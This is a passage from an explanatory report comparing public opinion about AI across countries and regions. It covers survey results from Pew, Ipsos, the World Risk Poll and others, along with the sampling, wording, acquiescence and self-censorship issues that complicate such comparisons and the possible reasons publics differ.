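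Worldwide opinion barely moved between the waves, but opinion within regions changed much more. In the countries that took part in both waves, the share who expected AI to mostly help fell from 40% to 39%, and the share who expected it to mostly harm fell from 30% to 28%.

The 2019 figures below come from *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), and the 2021 figures come from *World Risk Poll 2021* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). The 2021 figures for Africa and Europe are ranges because the foundation split Africa into four regions and Europe into three.

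| Region | Mostly help, 2019 | Mostly harm, 2019 | Mostly help, 2021 | Mostly harm, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 57% | 13% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | 22–30% | 33–51% |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | 38–48% | 27–35% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 33% | 34% |
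| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 30% | 34% |

East Asia was by far the most optimistic region both times. Chinese respondents make up most of its population-weighted result, but in 2021 South Koreans (70%) and Japanese (62%) were even more likely than Chinese (56%) to expect AI to mostly help.

The rest of Asia was not especially hopeful. South Asians were about evenly divided in both waves. Roupakia notes in *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* that Southeast Asians were less hopeful than the world as a whole in the World Risk Poll. Among men, 36% expected AI to mostly help, against 42% worldwide, and among women 30% did, against 35%. This result is more surprising, because Stanford HAI identifies Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic in recent surveys. Opinion may have improved since the poll, but Pew's 2025 result for Indonesia, the region's largest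 country, suggests that online samples also explain part of the difference.

In 2019, Africans were more likely to expect AI to help than to harm, while Europeans were more likely to expect harm. By 2021 this had reversed, with more people expecting harm than help in all four African regions and more expecting help in all three European regions. The different grouping of countries is not enough to explain the reversal. No African region exceeded 30% for "mostly help" in 2021, so no average of the four could come near the 41% recorded in 2019.

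It is hard to say how much of this was a real change of opinion. The phrase about machines deciding on their own may have made AI sound more dangerous, but that wouldn't explain why fewer people in Europe and the Americas predicted harm. At least 23 of the original countries were missing from the second wave, and the pandemic disrupted interviewing. Many people may also have had no settled view. In North America, the share who chose neither help nor harm rose from about 12% to 33%, which looks more like a difference in how interviewers handled "no opinion" than a change in what people thought.

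### Whether people in poorer countries were more optimistic

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries were more likely to expect harm from AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to mostly harm people, compared with 28% worldwide. The share was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. The ten countries where "mostly help" led by the widest margin were South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, China, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland, all of them rich except China.

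Even in the 2019 wave, there was no steady relationship between income and optimism about AI. That wave gives more support to the idea that poorer countries are keener on AI, because Africans were then more positive than Europeans. But Latin America, which is also poorer than Europe, was the most pessimistic region, and South Asia, which is poorer still, was split.

People in poorer countries were clearly keener on nuclear power and genetically modified food, the other two technologies in the 2019 poll. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reports that 52% of people in low-income countries expected nuclear power to mostly help and 21% expected it to mostly harm, whereas in high-income countries slightly more people expected harm than help. People in low-income countries were also nearly twice as likely as those in richer countries to expect genetically modified food to help. Support for it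 tended to be higher in countries where more people struggled to afford food and shelter. The correlation between support and a Gallup index of hardship, on which a higher score means less hardship, was −0.56.

This is some of the better evidence that need makes people more willing to accept a risky technology. Someone who is often hungry has reason to care less about the unknown long-term effects of a new crop. The benefit of AI was much less concrete to a Tanzanian in 2021, so the finding may not apply to AI until people can see a comparable use for it. Nuclear accidents and contaminated crops are also limited dangers compared with human extinction.

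The foundation suggests a reason for the pessimism about AI in low-income countries that resembles the critics' argument. People in countries that lead in a technology stand to gain from the growth it creates, while countries that adopt it late are only customers and may see more disruption than benefit. The United States does not fit this explanation, since 32% of Americans expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm. The foundation thinks religion may be part of the reason. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily life, 25% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. Worldwide the figures were 32% and 48%, and a gap remained among people with both internet access and higher education.

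People without internet access were also less hopeful. In 2021, 28% of them expected AI to mostly help, compared with 44% of those with access. Only 22% of people in low-income countries and 31% of people in South Asia had used the internet in the previous 30 days, so an online survey would have missed more than two thirds of both groups.

Missing answers affect these results too, as they do Pew's. Neudert and colleagues found that, in 2019, farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers were the least likely occupational group to expect harm from AI, at 28%, compared with 42% of construction and manufacturing workers. But agricultural workers were only 3 points more likely than that group to expect AI to help. Much of the gap in expected harm is due to the 17% of agricultural workers who said they did not know, compared with 7% of construction and manufacturing workers.

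## How samples and answer scales affect the comparison

Pew's interviewers reached people whom online panels miss, but they also asked a different question from the one Ipsos asks. When the two surveys' results for a country differ, either the sample or the question could be the reason. Countries are also harder to compare because people in some of them agree more readily, choose the middle option more often or have more to lose by complaining.

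### Ipsos and Pew side by side

Twenty-two of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey also took part in the 2026 Ipsos study, which found Asia and Latin America more positive than other regions. Asia was also the most positive in Pew's survey, but Latin America was less positive than Europe. In Pew's four Asian countries, people who were mainly concerned outnumbered people who were mainly excited by an average of 7 points. The margin was 22 points in Europe, 29 in Latin America, and 38 in the United States and Canada.

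Results for single countries can shift much more. The Ipsos figures below are from its 2024 wave, as reported in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, and the rest are from Poushter and colleagues.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Equally both (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 14% | 32% | 49% |
| Canada | 40% | 9% | 45% | 45% |
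| United States | 39% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 16% | 34% | 48% |

Indonesia and the Netherlands are 44 points apart in the Ipsos survey and almost identical in Pew's. The year between the surveys is unlikely to explain this discrepancy.

Some of the gap could be due to wording, because a person with mixed feelings can still think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. If everyone in Pew's survey who was mainly excited, or equally excited and concerned, agreed with the Ipsos statement, agreement would be 63% in Indonesia and 64% in the Netherlands. Ipsos's actual figure is well above that in Indonesia and far below it in the Netherlands. So either Ipsos sampled a different group of Indonesians than Pew did, or Indonesians and Dutch people with similar feelings respond differently to a statement in AI's favour.

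The Melbourne study also used online panels, and it is closer in time to Pew's survey because its fieldwork ended in the month that Pew's began. The next table covers eleven of the countries included in both surveys. Its last column gives the share of respondents who were mainly excited minus the share who were mainly concerned.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne) | Excited minus concerned (Pew) |
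|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 74% | −4 |
| India | 55% | −3 |
| South Korea | 49% | +6 |
| Brazil | 44% | −38 |
| Poland | 42% | −22 |
| Japan | 41% | −12 |
| Germany | 37% | −12 |
| Hungary | 37% | −15 |
| United Kingdom | 37% | −26 |
| United States | 35% | −40 |
| Australia | 30% | −36 |

The two orders are fairly similar. Their rank correlation is 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones), and it rises to 0.83 without Brazil. Nigeria, India and South Korea take the first three places in both columns, so their position doesn't depend on one pollster's sample or wording. Brazil's fall from fourth to tenth is much harder to explain. Separating the effects of sample and wording would require asking both kinds of sample the same question.

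Wording can also reverse the overall result. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart. Pew's survey found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality, and concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The finding on high-income countries supports the usual contrast between rich and poorer countries more clearly than Pew's 2025 results did. In Gallup's survey, positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew's 2025 survey, excitement outweighed concern in two of 25 countries.

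Those results are compatible, because someone can feel broadly positive about AI and still be more concerned than excited about its spread into daily life. But a writer can cite a reputable poll to describe the world as either optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

American opinion depends less on how the question is asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The share of positive answers varied, and was only 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys. Roser found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

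### Who is missing from online panels

In its standard methodological note, Ipsos describes its samples in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye and several other countries as more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" segment. Ipsos conducts its surveys online, except in India, where in recent waves it has interviewed about 1,800 of its roughly 2,200 respondents face to face.

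How much the offline population matters depends on its size and on how different its views are. If a share *q* of a country is online, a survey that reaches only those people overstates the favourable share by

(1 − *q*) × (favourable share online − favourable share offline)

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people with internet access were 16 points more likely than people without it to expect AI to mostly help, which gives a rough value for the second term. For *q*, the Internet and Mobile Association of India and the research company Kantar estimated that 55% of Indians were active internet users in 2023. International Telecommunication Union estimates for the same period are roughly 70% for Indonesia and 75% for South Africa. A purely online survey would then overstate the share of people who expect AI to mostly help by about 7 points in India, 5 in Indonesia and 4 in South Africa.

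These corrections are small compared with a gap of 44 points, but they are probably too small, because they are calculated as if panel members resembled other internet users. According to Poushter and colleagues, only 19% of Indians under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 41% of Germans aged 50 and over. If the young Indians on a panel follow technology news as closely as young Germans do, they don't represent young Indians in general, and weighting the sample by age wouldn't correct for that.

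Answers also vary with age. In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Outside India, Ipsos does not interview anyone older than 74.

Poor coverage can't explain East Asia's high scores, because nearly everyone in South Korea is online and the country also came out ahead in Pew's telephone survey. The results for Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa are the most doubtful. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) gives another reason to doubt those for Southeast Asia. It reports on a 2024 survey of 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes that field the same questions in each country. The survey asked about AI taking jobs, driverless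 cars and operations by robots. People in the Philippines were the most concerned about all three, while the Japanese and South Koreans were consistently more comfortable than others with the cars and the surgery. This isn't a direct test of the Ipsos result, since Filipinos may dislike robot surgeons but like chatbots.

### Agreeing with any statement

Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, while Pew asks them to choose between feelings. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could raise a country's score in the Ipsos survey but not in Pew's.

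A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a share *a* of the population agrees with anything, and that a share *t* of the others really holds the view in the statement. The observed agreement *p* is then

*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*

and solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement in one country and 40% in another, and that yes-sayers, who agree whatever the statement, make up 20% of the first country and 5% of the second. Excluding yes-sayers, agreement is 75% in the first country and about 37% in the second, so the gap shrinks only from 40 points to 38. If 40% of people in the first country are yes-sayers, agreement among the rest is 67% and the gap is still 30 points.

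The correction is small because most yes-sayers in a favourable country would have agreed anyway. They raise the score only if they would otherwise have disagreed, so the inflation is *a*(1 − *t*), where *a* is the share of yes-sayers and *t* is the share of people who would agree without yes-saying. Yes-saying could account for the whole gap only if about 68% of people in the first country agreed with any statement put to them.

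Published estimates are far below that. In their 2010 review, *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser report that on average 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In the model, yes-sayers agree with both versions, so their share, *a*, equals the difference between those two figures, or about 10%. However, much of this research comes from the United States, and the share may be higher elsewhere.

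Pew's data put a rough upper limit on the share of yes-sayers in some other countries. Pew asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. A yes-sayer, who gives a favourable answer to everything, would express trust in all four, so the share of yes-sayers can't exceed the lowest of the four results. In India the lowest was 27%, for trust in China, while 89% trusted India itself. In Nigeria the lowest was 46% and in Indonesia 54%. If 54% of Indonesians were yes-sayers, the formula would reduce the 80% who agreed with the Ipsos statement to 57%. Agreement in Indonesia would still be about 21 points higher than in the Netherlands, even if no Dutch respondent was a yes-sayer.

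That calculation is deliberately extreme. Many Indonesians presumably trust foreign regulators, and acquiescence tends to be more common among people with less schooling, who are scarce on Indonesian panels. But the trust question was not an agree-or-disagree item, so the ceiling may not apply exactly.

Acquiescence can distort comparisons more when countries have similar scores. If 60% agree in one country and 50% in another, a fifth of respondents in the first country agreeing regardless of the statement is enough to account for the whole difference. Acquiescence also raises agreement with the nervousness item, so it is a more likely explanation when a country scores high on both Ipsos items than when it scores high on benefits and low on nervousness.

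### Middle answers and "don't know"

Pew published the share of people who gave no answer, so their possible effect on the comparison can be tested. In India, 26% did not say how AI made them feel. If all of them had been mainly concerned, India's figure would have risen from 19% to 45%, still below the 50% in the United States. On the same assumption, Nigeria and Türkiye would have reached 44% and 46%, so all three countries are less concerned than the United States regardless of how the people who gave no answer felt. The test cannot show whether India is more or less concerned than the Netherlands, because the Dutch figure of 34% falls within India's possible range. The share of Indians who were mainly excited could be anything from 16% to 42%.

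Many published charts leave these people out of the calculation, which assumes that they would have answered like everybody else. That seems doubtful. When Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, adults aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to give an answer in India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Türkiye. If they also skipped the question about feelings more often, the published results overrepresent younger adults, who are usually more enthusiastic.

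The form of a question affects how many people say they have no view. Pew didn't mention "not sure" in its question about feelings, and only 1% of Japanese respondents gave no answer. It did mention that option in its questions about regulation, and between 20% and 37% of Japanese respondents chose it. In South Korea, the share rose from 1% to between 15% and 24%. Regulation by foreign powers is a harder subject, but 21% of Japanese respondents were unsure even about regulation by Japan. This makes it more likely that some of the 55% of Japanese and 61% of South Koreans who answered "equally" felt neither.

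Cultural differences in how people use answer scales may also affect the comparison. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, found that Japanese and Chinese students used the midpoint more than American students did, and that Americans used the extremes more. The differences were generally small and did not change how the countries compared on average. But pollsters often report the share of people above some point on the scale, which is more sensitive than an average to a preference for the middle.

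### Translation and different standards

"Excited" is hard to translate. Its French cognate, *excité*, suggests agitation or arousal, so a translator might prefer *enthousiaste*, which is closer to "enthusiastic" and leaves out the restlessness. "Concerned" can mean anything from mild interest to real worry, and if a language has only a strong word for it, fewer people will choose that answer. Pollsters can catch plain errors by having a second translator put the questionnaire back into English, but that won't show whether two words are equally strong.

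Even with a perfect translation, answers would be hard to compare across countries because people judge themselves by local standards. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that mattered to them. The Chinese reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less influence. When they compared people's answers about themselves with these ratings, the Mexicans came out as having more say, and over 40% of the Chinese had rated their own influence below that of an imaginary person who suffered in silence.

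Pollsters could adapt this method to AI by describing, for example, a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot once a week and finds it handy, then asking people to rate how excited the shopkeeper is. Without such a check, a high score in one country might reflect a lower standard for what counts as excitement.

Even a modest difference in the standards people use when answering could change the rankings, because differences between countries are small relative to the disagreement within them. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country. If the share is 6% and the distributions are bell-shaped, a country's typical distance from the international average is about a quarter of a person's typical distance from the national average. If one country were that far above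 the international average in worry and another that far below it, a random person from the more worried country would be more worried than a random person from the other only about 64% of the time. An answering habit that raised everyone's reported worry by that same distance in an average country would lift the country into roughly the top sixth.

### Caution under authoritarian governments

People may also hide what they think. This matters most for China, where praising AI is the safe answer because the government promotes it as a national priority.

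Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. They show one group a few harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, researchers can infer that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, without asking anyone to admit it.

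In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments online in China. Measured support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher with direct questions than with lists. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that over 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% when the researchers used lists.

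Neither experiment concerned AI, and criticising AI is presumably much safer than criticising the party. Subtracting 25 points from China's results would still give a pessimistic bound. The share of Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study who thought the benefits outweigh the risks would fall from 69% to 44%, about the average for all 47 countries. Trust in AI in Edelman's October 2025 poll would fall from 87% to 62%, still nearly twice the American figure.

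Caution among respondents in China affects averages for Asia and for emerging economies that include China, but it does not directly affect a claim about non-developer countries. Similar caution could affect results from non-developer countries under authoritarian rule, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These are three of the seven non-developer countries in the Melbourne study where a majority thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

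## Why publics differ in their view of AI

Differences in samples and answer scales probably explain some of the variation between countries. The usual explanation for the rest is income, since people in poorer countries may expect to gain more from AI. Other explanations include fear of job loss, knowledge of AI, age, trust in institutions, and attitudes to science and the press. Most of these factors explain differences within a country better than differences between countries.

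### Patterns within countries and between them

In many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. The same pattern does not appear when countries are compared with each other. The share of people in a country who had heard a lot about AI has a correlation of −0.12 with the share who were mainly excited and +0.36 with the share who were mainly concerned, so concern is, if anything, more common in countries where awareness is higher.

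Awareness of AI and concern about it are weakly correlated across the 25 countries (0.36). The correlation could be due to chance, and it falls to 0.23 if the calculation excludes people who didn't say how they felt.

Some invented figures show how both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that 10% of people in one country know a lot about AI, and that 40% of them are excited about it, compared with 30% of everyone else. In a second country, half of the people know a lot about AI, and 20% of them are excited, compared with 10% of the rest. In both countries, the excited share is 10 points higher among people who know a lot, yet 31% of all people are excited in the first country and only 15% in the second. Something other than knowledge lowers excitement in both groups in the second country, and anyone who looks only at national averages could wrongly conclude that knowledge makes people less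 excited.

Researchers can use a multilevel model to separate differences between countries from differences among people within each country. The model gives each country its own starting level, then estimates what predicts differences among its people. Two countries may differ because one has more young people, for example, or because age is more closely linked to opinion in one than in the other. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, tests for both possibilities. Countries' starting levels may also differ for reasons that nobody measured.

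Unmeasured factors seem to explain much of the difference between countries' views of AI. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from the winter of 2019–20. Among people with an opinion, South Koreans and Japanese were each about 22 points more likely than Germans to call AI a good thing for society. After Rice and Wu controlled for sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, views of science and exposure to science news, the gap with Germany was about 24 points for South Korea and 19 for Japan, so these characteristics explained almost none of it.

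### Income and jobs

In online surveys, optimism about AI mostly falls as countries get richer, as we would expect if it were driven by expected gains in income. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, every country in an Ipsos survey with a GDP per head below $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while richer countries were the most cautious, apart from Singapore. *Global Technology Climate*, by the German market research institute NIM, finds that optimism about technology in general also falls as GDP per head rises, even after controlling for age and education. In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, and Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

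The World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, shows a less clear pattern. Its latest wave, from 2024 and 2025, asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. It sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The percentages below weight each country equally and exclude people who had no opinion or had never heard of AI.

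| Group | Countries | AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Secular and liberal | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |

The group of mostly rich countries ranks in the middle, with poorer countries above and below it. The first group's lead is also somewhat doubtful, because a relatively large share of Indonesians and Egyptians had no opinion.

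Edelman found that, within countries, better-off people usually view AI more favourably. Flanders and Nungsari found the same in several of the social groups they studied, using a measure that combines education, income, occupation and place of residence. This counts against the explanation that people favour AI because they need the money, but is consistent with the explanation that they favour it because they expect to gain from it. For example, a software developer in Nairobi needs extra money less than a Kenyan farmer does, but has more reason to think that AI will bring her some.

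None of these regression studies includes a question about whether AI will raise the respondent's own income or improve the local clinic, so the role of public services in particular is largely a guess.

Expectations about jobs fit the country rankings better than income does. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, about two thirds expected the opposite. Job expectations also fit the rankings of Japan and South Korea, which the income explanation fits poorly.

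But people who already like AI tend to predict good things from it, so their optimism may explain their positive view of its effect on jobs, rather than the reverse. Experience of job losses doesn't go with pessimism either, since the Melbourne study found more of it in emerging economies, which were more optimistic. Fear of losing one's own job is also less common than the debate about jobs might suggest. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, only 11% of respondents thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, while 56% thought it unlikely.

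### Knowledge, use and age

The link between awareness and concern reverses in the online surveys. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports more AI training and literacy in emerging economies, where people are also more optimistic about AI.

Kiss and Rosa-García's *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025) used the same study's national averages for 47 countries. A country's democracy score alone accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance of AI between countries. Adding average knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and the share of people with training raised this to 88%.

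The link between knowledge and acceptance is weaker evidence for the knowledge explanation than it appears, because respondents rated their own knowledge in the same questionnaire. If a country's panel consists largely of urban graduates, or its members tend to choose high ratings, the country will score high on both knowledge and acceptance. The figures for use have the same weakness. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most Western countries. Yet Stanford HAI notes that in population-wide data, adoption rises with GDP per head.

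The evidence is more consistent within countries. In the EU-wide survey about AI at work used in *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, people who knew that their own workplace used AI were more favourable to employers using it to gather information on job applicants. But *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the British research institute GovAI, notes that people who understand AI better can also worry more about certain risks. Someone who has read a lot about AI may be optimistic about it and also take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

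Views of AI differ by age within many countries. Poushter and colleagues found that in Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. Poorer countries have younger populations, so age might seem to explain their lower concern.

Age differences between populations can't explain much of the variation in concern about AI. Among the countries where Pew found a significant age gap in concern, the median gap was 17 points. At that size, moving a quarter of a country's adults from the over-50 group to the under-35 group would lower concern by about 4 points, but the share of adults who are mainly concerned ranges from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States. Pew also found no significant age gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria, the countries where a young population was supposed to matter. Younger Americans were also more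 likely to be mainly concerned than older Germans (47% of Americans under 35, compared with 35% of Germans aged 50 and over).

### Trust in governments and companies

Of the explanations here, only trust is related to views of AI in the same direction within countries and between them. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the excited group did, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Across the 25 countries, those with more trust in their own country as a regulator tended to have less concern about AI. The correlation is −0.51, and it hardly changes when people who didn't answer the question about concern are excluded.

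Some of this may be circular, because people who think AI is harmless have little reason to doubt that someone can regulate it. General trust in institutions is less prone to this problem. In their 2019–20 data, Rice and Wu averaged trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders on a four-point scale. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a favourable opinion of AI by 1.66, which would raise a 50% chance of being favourable to about 62%. Trust in business leaders mattered most, and trust in the military did not matter.

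People in more democratic countries are less favourable towards AI. When Kiss and Rosa-García took democracy into account, the gap by which emerging economies led in acceptance and trust shrank by 35% to 40%. After controls for AI literacy, GDP per head, age, sex and education, people in a country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index rated AI about a third of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to authorities making decisions without explanation may object less to AI systems that work the same way.

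Respondents' caution in China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can't fully explain the pattern, because it remained when Kiss and Rosa-García dropped those countries. But the full model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor, and small changes in the data or model can easily alter such estimates.

### Attitudes to science, and the news

The best predictor of whether someone likes AI is whether they like science and technology in general. Flanders and Nungsari considered 287 survey questions and found that the one about whether science and technology make the world better or worse was a much stronger predictor than any other. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. Rice and Wu likewise found that a favourable view of science was associated with a favourable view of AI in 19 of 20 economies.

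Optimism about science is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves open why some people are more optimistic about science than others. It also doesn't explain differences between countries. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the most favourable view of AI and the lowest optimism about science. In the secular and liberal group, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots (roughly, someone in the top sixth) was 14 points more likely to think AI good for humanity. The difference was 8 points in the mixed group. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it was slightly negative and too uncertain to interpret.

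Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on 23 countries at a time and tested it on the one left out. When given one person who thought AI was good and another who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which 65% of the time on average. In each of the same four countries, it did so less than 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Favourable views of AI seem to have largely different causes in Bangladesh and Canada.

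Media coverage is the hardest explanation to judge, because these studies measure how much news people follow and not what that news contains. If alarming coverage made Western publics pessimistic, people there who follow the news closely should be more negative than those who follow it less. Rice and Wu found no sign of this for science news. People who saw more of it were significantly more favourable to AI in Australia, South Korea and Sweden, with no significant difference in the other 17 economies. The overall effect was small: each step up the scale from "never" to "often" multiplied the odds of a favourable view by 1.09. But the data predate ChatGPT, and coverage of AI has changed a great deal since.

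### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Latin America

The next table combines the survey that Rice and Wu analysed with Pew's 2025 results. The two questions about AI differ, so the first and last columns do not show a trend.

| Country | AI is good for society, 2019–20 | Trust own country to regulate AI, 2025 | Mainly concerned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 84.5% | 89% | 19% |
| South Korea | 78.4% | 55% | 16% |
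| Japan | 77.9% | 41% | 28% |
| Australia | 58.8% | 65% | 49% |
| United States | 56.3% | 44% | 50% |
| Brazil | 55.4% | 36% | 48% |
| Germany | 54.1% | 70% | 29% |

India ranked first in 2019–20, followed by Singapore at 82.7% and then Taiwan. Malaysia, much poorer than neighbouring Singapore, was at 54.3%, slightly below the United States. Rich Asian economies were therefore already among the most favourable to AI before ChatGPT, and income explained little of the pattern even then.

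Trust in regulation may well explain the public's view of AI in Singapore, where 81% of people trust their government to regulate it, the highest share in the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI reports. It doesn't explain the view in Japan, where people trust their country to regulate AI less than Americans trust theirs. Japan's animist tradition and friendly fictional robots are a popular explanation, but *GAAIS-J*, which tests a Japanese version of a standard questionnaire on AI attitudes, notes that later research found attitudes to robots more similar across cultures than this explanation assumes. Another possible explanation is that Japan's ageing population needs helpers, which would fit the Japanese expectation that AI will create jobs.

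Japanese opinion of AI may need less explaining than it appears to, because the Japanese are perhaps better described as unalarmed than as enthusiastic. In November 2024, *Beyond the machine* surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom on how much they trusted AI, using a scale from 1 to 7. The Japanese averaged 3.41 and the British 2.48. This gap of about 0.7 standard deviations is large, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4.

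South Korea was the least concerned country in Pew's survey, and of the explanations considered here, only expectations about jobs predict this. South Korea is rich and democratic, its awareness of AI is low for a rich country, and its trust in its own regulation is at the median.

Latin America also fits the income explanation poorly, because its people are poorer than Europeans but no less worried. The reason may be distrust of those in charge. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were all below Pew's median for trust in their own country to regulate AI. The four Latin American countries in the World Values Survey data belong to the mixed group, where confidence in institutions was low. People who like what AI can do but doubt that anyone will control it would report both high expected benefits and high concern, as Latin Americans did in the Melbourne study.

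### Which kinds of optimism would last

Optimism based on expected gains is fragile because the gains may not arrive. Britain may be an early example. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and suggests that AI has not lived up to the hype. Only 35% said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. Nigerians and Indians expect more from AI than Britons did, so their optimism could fall further, but real improvements in work or medicine could equally make it more secure.

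Hopes about jobs are vulnerable in the same way, and a wave of call-centre layoffs would test them in India sooner than in most places.

People's trust in their government to regulate AI can fall when their party loses an election. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to do this in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office. In most of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. This matters most in India, where 71% of adults had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI. A scandal or a change of government could affect Indian opinion of AI even if the technology stayed the same.

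A general belief in scientific progress should be more durable because it doesn't depend on one product or one government. It would keep opinion of AI stable mainly in countries such as Canada, Japan and Sweden, where the belief is common and closely linked to views of AI. Opinion is more favourable in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, but this belief doesn't support it there. East Asia's optimism also looks fairly durable, if only because Japan and South Korea stood out as optimistic both before ChatGPT and in 2025.

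## How opinion has changed since ChatGPT's release

Between late 2021 and mid-2023, people in many countries became much more nervous about AI. Since then the averages have moved by only a point or two a year. People in sceptical Western countries also came to see more benefits in AI, which brought their views closer to those in Latin America but not to those in Southeast Asia.

Ipsos has the longest international series. It ran the first survey in November and December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported the results in *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It has repeated the items on benefits and nervousness every year since 2023. The item on excitement first appears in *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), so it has no pre-ChatGPT baseline.

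Sampling flaws distort comparisons over time less than comparisons between countries. If a Brazilian panel is always too urban, Brazil's score may be too high every year, but the change from one year to the next can still be about right. The same is true if people in a country tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. This doesn't hold if the panel's makeup changes, for example because poorer people come online and join it.

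### How a changing list of countries affects the average

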